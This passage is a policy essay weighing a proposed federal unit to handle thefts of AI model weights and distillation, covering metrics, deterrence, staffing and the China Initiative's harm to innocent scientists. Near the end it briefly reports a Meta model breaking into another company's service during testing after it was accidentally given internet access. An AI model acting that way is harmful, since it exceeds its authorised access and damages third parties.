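South Korea's experience counts against separating intelligence from investigation. In 2024 its intelligence service lost the power to investigate spying, and it now has to hand such cases to the police. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea faces pressure to close counterintelligence gaps*, a former intelligence official warns that handing a case to an agency that hasn't followed it from the beginning can cause delay. The two bodies can still cooperate. In August prosecutors indicted a former Chinese military signals specialist for intercepting fighter jets' communications, after the intelligence service had detected the activity and worked with the police.

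The FBI seems the best host for a unit that receives reports of stolen weights. In the Larkfield case, the most valuable steps came in the first day, and several required investigators with legal powers. The FBI can borrow engineers from CAISI and an analyst from the NSA more easily than either agency could get agents and warrants. The argument for the FBI is weaker for distillation, because the distillers are mostly abroad and the main result of an investigation is a warning.

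An FBI unit would need two protections to win companies' trust. The first is a written promise that a developer can report a theft without committing itself to a prosecution, although the government could not promise to ignore a crime. The second is a rule that lets the head of the unit warn another developer that is in immediate danger, even if an investigator objects.

The agency given this task should keep it for several years. South Korean prosecutors lost their remaining investigative powers on 2 October 2026 and had 90 days to pass their cases to other bodies. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Law firm partner arrested as Samsung tech theft probe widens* describes how this affected an investigation into designs stolen from a Samsung subsidiary. With less than a month left, the prosecutors still had to establish whether the designs had reached China.

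### How could anyone tell whether it works?

A unit that gets credit for each report will collect many trivial ones. If a developer finds 24,000 false accounts, one report about the campaign behind them would be more useful than a separate report on each account.

Estimates of prevented damage are just as unreliable. South Korea's technology police claim to have prevented more than 10 trillion won (about $7 billion) of damage by arresting people in a handful of cases. That figure depends on what the thieves would have done with the technology and what the owners would have lost. The national police recovered 2.34 billion won (about $1.6 million) in criminal proceeds in 2025, which is a firmer number but a poor measure of a secret's value.

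Success rates can also mislead. In 2025, IC3's recovery team froze $679 million, which was 58% of the money in the 3,900 cases it took on but only about 3% of all losses reported to IC3 that year. The team may have been right to choose cases where it could still act, but a reader needs both percentages to judge its results.

Speed would be a better measure for an AI theft unit. The unit could publish the median and longest times from a report to the first preservation request and to the first warning. It could also publish the share of warnings that led another company to find something and the share that proved mistaken. Publishing the share of mistaken warnings would discourage the unit from issuing them indiscriminately.

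The unit should also check its own judgement by scoring its predictions. It could give each prediction a probability, p, for example that another developer will find the same intruder within a month, and then record the outcome, o, as 1 if this happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is the average of (p − o)² over all predictions, and lower is better. An analyst who says 80% ten times and is right eight times scores 0.16. With the same outcomes, claiming certainty every time would score 0.20, and saying 50% every time would score 0.25.

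Real thefts may be too rare to test the unit properly, so developers could help with exercises. Two companies might each send a mock report, with one shared payment detail hidden among hundreds of others, to see whether the analysts connect the two reports. When a real theft becomes public, an outside auditor could check whether the unit already knew about it, and whether it had heard from the victim or from the press.

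## Is a dedicated unit the best response?

Better security at AI developers would prevent more thefts than a team that receives reports. A small unit would still be worth having, because it would cost little and could warn companies that no single victim would know to warn. Critics can object that it would act too late, have too little to do, serve private interests and put innocent people at risk.

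### Would its help come too late?

A sceptic would spend the unit's budget on prevention instead, because nobody can retrieve weights once they have left a developer's network. Writing about hacking in general, Goldsmith and Williams (2018) argued in *The Failure of the United States’ Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy* that American companies had too little incentive to invest in protecting their secrets.

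Spending the unit's budget on prevention instead would achieve little. At the salaries that frontier developers advertise, the $2.5 million to $4 million a year for twenty federal employees would pay for only 8 to 13 engineers, or about two at each of five developers. The developers can afford to hire these engineers themselves, and a law requiring it would cost taxpayers very little.

A report can also warn other companies, and even a failed attempt reveals which route the thief tried.

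A quick response can sometimes spare the victim losses too. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) covers 164 publicly known attempts to steal American companies' secrets between 1995 and 2024. Within five years of a successful theft, the victims' revenue and research spending were about 40% lower than expected based on similar firms. When the thief failed to deliver the secret, the victim suffered no measurable loss. In one such case, agents arrested David Lee, a technical director at the paint maker Valspar, after he had copied its secrets but before he could take them to a new employer in Shanghai.

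An arrest between the copying and the delivery can therefore be very valuable. Such an arrest is more realistic when an engineer carries the files abroad in person than when an intruder sends the weights abroad overnight. The 40% figure may also be too high for AI. Kao and Tadepalli could study only detected thefts, and the losses were concentrated in industries that spend relatively little on research, whereas AI developers spend heavily on research and replace their models within months.

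### Have indictments deterred theft?

A unit that identified thieves might also discourage others from stealing. The closest evidence comes from charges against foreign hackers, most of whom live where American police cannot arrest them.

In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with economic espionage. In September 2015 China's president, Xi Jinping, promised President Obama that China would not hack American companies to steal secrets for Chinese companies. Reports of Chinese theft then declined. Supporters of the indictments gave them some of the credit, and WGBH's *Charges Against Chinese Hackers Are Now Common* (2019) quotes James Lewis, a security specialist in Washington, saying "the Chinese hate the indictments".

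Goldsmith and Williams call the strategy a "magnificent failure". They think the decline had two other causes: Chinese hackers got better at hiding, and Xi cracked down on hackers working without permission. Several of the thefts in later indictments happened after his promise.

The disagreement is hard to settle because the figures would fall whether hackers had stopped or had learned to hide. *Attribution by Indictment*, a law article, also concludes that the cause of the decline is unclear.

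Arrests have been rare. In *What's the Point of Charging Foreign State-Linked Hackers?*, Maurer and Hinck (2019) counted 93 foreigners whom the Justice Department had charged since 2013 with state-linked hacking or online influence operations. Few had faced trial. Some suspects do make the mistake of travelling abroad. Italian police arrested Xu Zewei, whom the United States accuses of taking part in a huge Chinese hacking campaign in 2021, while he was on holiday in Milan. Uren reports that Italy has since extradited him.

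Getting a defendant into court does not guarantee a verdict either. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old case against Chinese steel companies accused of stealing DuPont's method for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment. The trial had begun a few days earlier, according to Berg (2026), *DOJ Drops Trade Secrets Case Against DuPont Rival Mid-Trial*.

Goldsmith and Williams argue that charges without punishment can even make the government look weak. Their argument was stronger in 2018, when the government had not yet sanctioned any Chinese company for commercial hacking. It has since imposed sanctions under the 2022 Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, although Mondaq's *FBI Warns Of Evolving Tactics In Trade Secret Theft And Economic Espionage* reports that the first came only in 2026.

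Maurer and Hinck agree that charges have not persuaded states to stop, but they see other benefits. Prosecutors need enough evidence to show a grand jury or a judge probable cause, which makes an indictment more credible than a bare accusation. The agencies' advisory on distillation would probably have contained fewer errors if its drafters had had to meet the same standard. An indictment can also show other victims that reporting a theft may lead to charges.

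Charges can also support other penalties. In 2018 the Commerce Department cut off the Chinese chipmaker Fujian Jinhua from American parts in the same week that prosecutors accused it of stealing chip designs. But a penalty imposed before trial can be mistaken. A judge acquitted the company in 2024, long after the export ban had severely damaged its plans.

Deterrence is therefore a weak reason to create a unit, at least where the thief works for a foreign state. Deterrence is more plausible for employees in the United States, whom agents can arrest. Even so, Linwei Ding's sentence of less than a year is unlikely to deter an engineer who expects to run his own company.

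### Would it have enough to do?

The 164 attempts that Kao and Tadepalli found amount to five or six a year across all American industries. There might be one or two serious thefts of model weights a year, or none.

A team of twenty works about 35,000 hours a year. If a serious theft occupied ten of them for ten weeks, or about 4,000 hours, two such thefts a year would use less than a quarter of the team's time. Analysing reports of distillation could fill the rest, but the unit would then spend most of its time on the cases where the public has least at stake.

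The unit could be worth its cost even if it were idle for much of the time. If it cost $8 million a year, including offices and equipment, it would pay for itself by preventing one loss of $40 million every five years. Google reportedly spent nearly five times that amount on training Gemini Ultra. This calculation does not estimate how likely the unit would be to succeed.

Engineers who understand large models are scarce in government, and other offices need them. In a trained reserve, they would keep their usual jobs and come together when a developer reported a serious theft.

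A reserve also has weaknesses. The reservists' own offices would be least willing to release them during a hacking campaign that hit many companies at once. Nobody would compare reports made months apart unless that were someone's job. A developer might also not know whom to contact.

Permanent teams make more sense where the work is steady. Matthew Olsen, then head of the Justice Department's national security division, announced a National Security Cyber Section in 2023 (*Assistant Attorney General Matthew G. Olsen Delivers Remarks at Hoover Institution*). That section deals with cyber threats to every industry, so its workload does not depend on thefts from five or six AI companies.

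The best arrangement is probably a permanent core of about six people and a reserve of fourteen. The core would take calls, keep the case database, get to know the developers and run exercises. Its salaries would cost roughly $1 million a year. Agencies lending reservists would have to agree in advance to release them within hours. If the core needed the reserve for more than half the year, the government would have good reason to make some of the reserve posts permanent.

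### Should taxpayers protect AI companies?

China's commerce ministry has complained that the US government is protecting a few companies' commercial interests. Americans who have no sympathy for the ministry might still agree, and ask why they should pay for that protection.

The objection is weak when someone steals the weights of a dangerous model, because the thief could use it to harm people other than the developer's shareholders. Theft may also cause wider economic losses. Kao and Tadepalli found that American exports fell by 40% over a decade in industries where spies had succeeded. They are less confident of this result than of the losses to individual firms, because China's exports rose even in industries where spies had failed.

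Distillation is a harder case because its legal status is unsettled and the developer mainly loses revenue and part of its lead. Developers can also exchange warnings through the Frontier Model Forum. The unit could reasonably compare reports of distillation with foreign intelligence and issue warnings, while leaving developers to pay for detection.

Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that many of the developers making these accusations also face accusations of copying. A company does not lose the protection of the law because someone is suing it, so the accusations against developers are no reason to ignore a break-in. But novelists and photographers may fairly ask why the government would give developers a dedicated unit and leave creators to hire their own lawyers.

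Copyright lawsuits could also discourage developers from reporting thefts. A developer whose data recipes were stolen would have to tell the unit what it had trained on, and authors' lawyers might later demand that report. Congress could keep the report out of copyright suits, as CIRCIA does for the reports it requires, without protecting the developer's original records. Authors could then still obtain any evidence that would have been available to them without the theft.

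### The danger to innocent people

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to counter Chinese theft of American technology and secrets. By 2021 it had brought more than 70 cases, according to Kao and Tadepalli. About 20 of the defendants were academics in the United States, and prosecutors had formally accused only one of them of stealing secrets, according to an MIT Technology Review investigation cited by The Wire China. The charges against others included grant fraud and failing to disclose ties to Chinese institutions.

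Some of these cases succeeded, including that of Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist convicted by a jury over his undisclosed Chinese ties, but others collapsed. Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, was the first academic to stand trial under the Initiative. His trial ended without a verdict, and he was later acquitted. The China Project's *Inside the DOJ’s China Initiative with the MIT Technology Review* describes criticism of the prosecutors for relying on false evidence. In January 2022 the department dropped all charges against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

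Feng Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, also eventually cleared his name. According to the rights organisation Freedom House, he had to borrow hundreds of thousands of dollars from relatives and members of his church to pay his lawyers.

A technical unit could help prevent mistaken prosecutions like that of the physicist Xiaoxing Xi. In 2015 prosecutors charged him with wire fraud, claiming that he had shared information about a sensitive device called a pocket heater. Gorski and Toomey (2021), two civil liberties lawyers, write that the case rested on facts that were entirely wrong. A specialist could have caught the error before Xi was arrested.

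#### The effect on scientists

Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, studied a related crackdown. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, began asking universities to investigate scientists who might have hidden foreign funding. They compared about 35,000 American scientists who had previously published with colleagues in China to 78,000 who had worked with colleagues in other countries. After 2018 the first group published about 2% fewer medical papers than expected, and their papers received about 10% fewer citations. The decline began before the pandemic, so Covid is unlikely to explain all of it. Because the study is about the NIH's investigations, it is only indirect evidence about the China Initiative.

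*Caught in the Crossfire* (2022) surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities about the China Initiative. It linked fear and feeling unwelcome to plans to leave the country. The respondents were volunteers rather than a random sample, and according to the paper, their answers probably exaggerate the Initiative's harm.

The same reaction among AI engineers could defeat the purpose of a theft unit. An engineer who leaves for a Chinese company out of fear takes years of knowledge with them, and much of that transfer would be legal. Engineers of Chinese origin are also among the most likely to be approached by foreign recruiters, and the unit would need them to report such approaches.

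#### Why the department ended it

Olsen (2022) announced the end of the Initiative that February in *Countering Nation-State Threats*. He maintained that genuine security concerns had driven the department's work, but acknowledged that grouping the cases under one country's name had created a "harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. He also cited fear among scientists and lost trust in communities that China's government targets.

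Lawmakers removed a provision to revive the China Initiative from a 2026 spending bill after 82 civil rights organisations objected, according to NextShark's *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*. *‘China Initiative 2.0’* (Seth, 2026) quotes lawyers and activists who say the Trump administration has nevertheless stepped up its targeting of Chinese scientists.

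In Bloomberg's *Silicon Valley Prosecutor Targets Foreign Corporate Spying*, Craig Missakian, the top federal prosecutor in the San Francisco area, says a link to an adversary such as China or Iran is a "plus factor" when he decides whether to bring charges. He also says his office will never target people for their nationality or ethnicity. The two statements are compatible if the link is evidence about the theft, such as a payment from a foreign company, and not merely the suspect's birthplace.

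Past cases give an investigator little reason to start with Chinese employees. China was the beneficiary in 79% of the attempts in Kao and Tadepalli's collection, but that is 129 cases in three decades, in a country with several million residents of Chinese origin. The share also depends partly on where investigators chose to look.

Publicity can add to the suspicion. *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (Kim, 2021) studied defendants charged under the 1996 law on trade-secret theft. According to MIT Technology Review, Kim found that the Justice Department had issued press releases about 80% of Asian defendants but only 51% of those with Western names.

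Olsen's division took over supervision of the academic cases and promised to weigh the evidence of intent, the seriousness of the conduct and its connection to national or economic security. A new unit could copy those rules and add others.

| What went wrong | Safeguard for a new unit |
|---|---|
| Prosecutors misunderstood the technology in Xi's case | An engineer with no role in the investigation checks the technical claims before any arrest or charge, except in an emergency |
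| Prosecutors pursued paperwork offences in a campaign against theft | The unit takes a case only if there is evidence of a stolen asset or false accounts, and leaves disclosure errors to employers and funders |
| The Initiative's name cast suspicion on one group | The unit names no country in its title and opens no case on ancestry, nationality or family ties alone |
| Officials publicised some defendants more than others | One rule covers all announcements, and the unit publicises dropped charges and acquittals as widely as charges |
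| Outsiders had to compile the record themselves | The unit publishes yearly totals of cases, charges and outcomes |

The technical check might take a day or two. That delay matters little for a charge, but it could give a suspect time to flee before an arrest. The first rule therefore needs an exception for emergencies, allowing the arrest to come first and the check immediately afterwards.

### Standards, testing and chip controls

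A security standard is meant to prevent theft. It could require developers to limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights, restrict who can open the files and keep access logs for two years. RAND's security levels already provide a scale for such requirements. The unit would complement the standard, because its cases would show which measures had failed and its analysts could examine the logs. The unit and the standard would compete for a few security engineers, but most of the people implementing the standard would work for developers.

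One kind of government testing measures what a model can do. Pardesi and Dey (2026) report in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* that in August 2026 the White House invited developers to discuss a newly finalised, voluntary framework for cybersecurity tests of advanced models. Officials told developers that open-weight models would be exempt. Test results could help a unit judge how dangerous a stolen model is.

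Government specialists could also test whether someone could steal a developer's model. With the developer's permission, they could try to copy a dummy file as large as the real weights past its defences. This would probably prevent more thefts than waiting for developers to report them, and it needs the same scarce people as the unit: machine-learning engineers and investigators who know how intruders work.

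The reserve could resolve this conflict, because its specialists could test developers' defences in normal times and join the core when a theft occurred. Developers might hesitate to invite testers who also work with the FBI, so the testers would have to promise not to share the weaknesses they found without the company's consent. They would also need to contain their own tools. Pardesi and Dey report that a Meta model broke into another company's service after a testing contractor accidentally gave it internet access.

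Uren considers export controls on chips the most effective tool the United States has against Chinese AI developers, and expects sharing information about distillation to make only "some difference". He describes the two as complementary. His evidence is mostly about training. DeepSeek tried to train its V4 model on Huawei's chips, failed and went back to Nvidia's, which delayed the release.

Running a finished model is easier, and DeepSeek uses Huawei's chips for that. One copy of a stolen trillion-parameter model needs about eight recent Nvidia chips. If smugglers tried to bring in 100,000 such chips and the authorities stopped 99% of them, the remaining 1,000 could still run 125 copies. That is far too few for a popular chatbot but could be plenty for a hacking group. Chip controls are therefore much better at limiting how widely a thief can use a stolen model, and how quickly a rival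 can build on it, than at preventing its misuse.

Enforcing these controls also takes prosecutors and investigators whom a theft unit would need. Olsen's former division handles espionage, trade-secret theft and breaches of export rules. Federal prosecutors were pursuing a hardware-smuggling case in March 2026, when the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced charges against three men accused of diverting AI servers to China.

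| Measure | What it does best | How the unit relates to it | Staff that both need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security standards | Prevent thefts and preserve evidence | Complements it: cases show which rules to change | A few security engineers |
| Testing of developers' defences | Finds weaknesses before a thief does | Competes with it unless the testers serve as the reserve | Machine-learning engineers and intrusion specialists |
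| Chip controls | Limit large-scale use and further training | Complements it: a traced theft can identify a company to restrict | Prosecutors, counterintelligence analysts and China specialists |

If the government could fill only a handful of technical posts, it should assign those people to testing first and have them respond to theft reports as they arrive. If prosecutors were scarce, they should put a theft case ahead of a smuggling case when the suspected thief is about to leave the country, because the smuggling case can wait a week.
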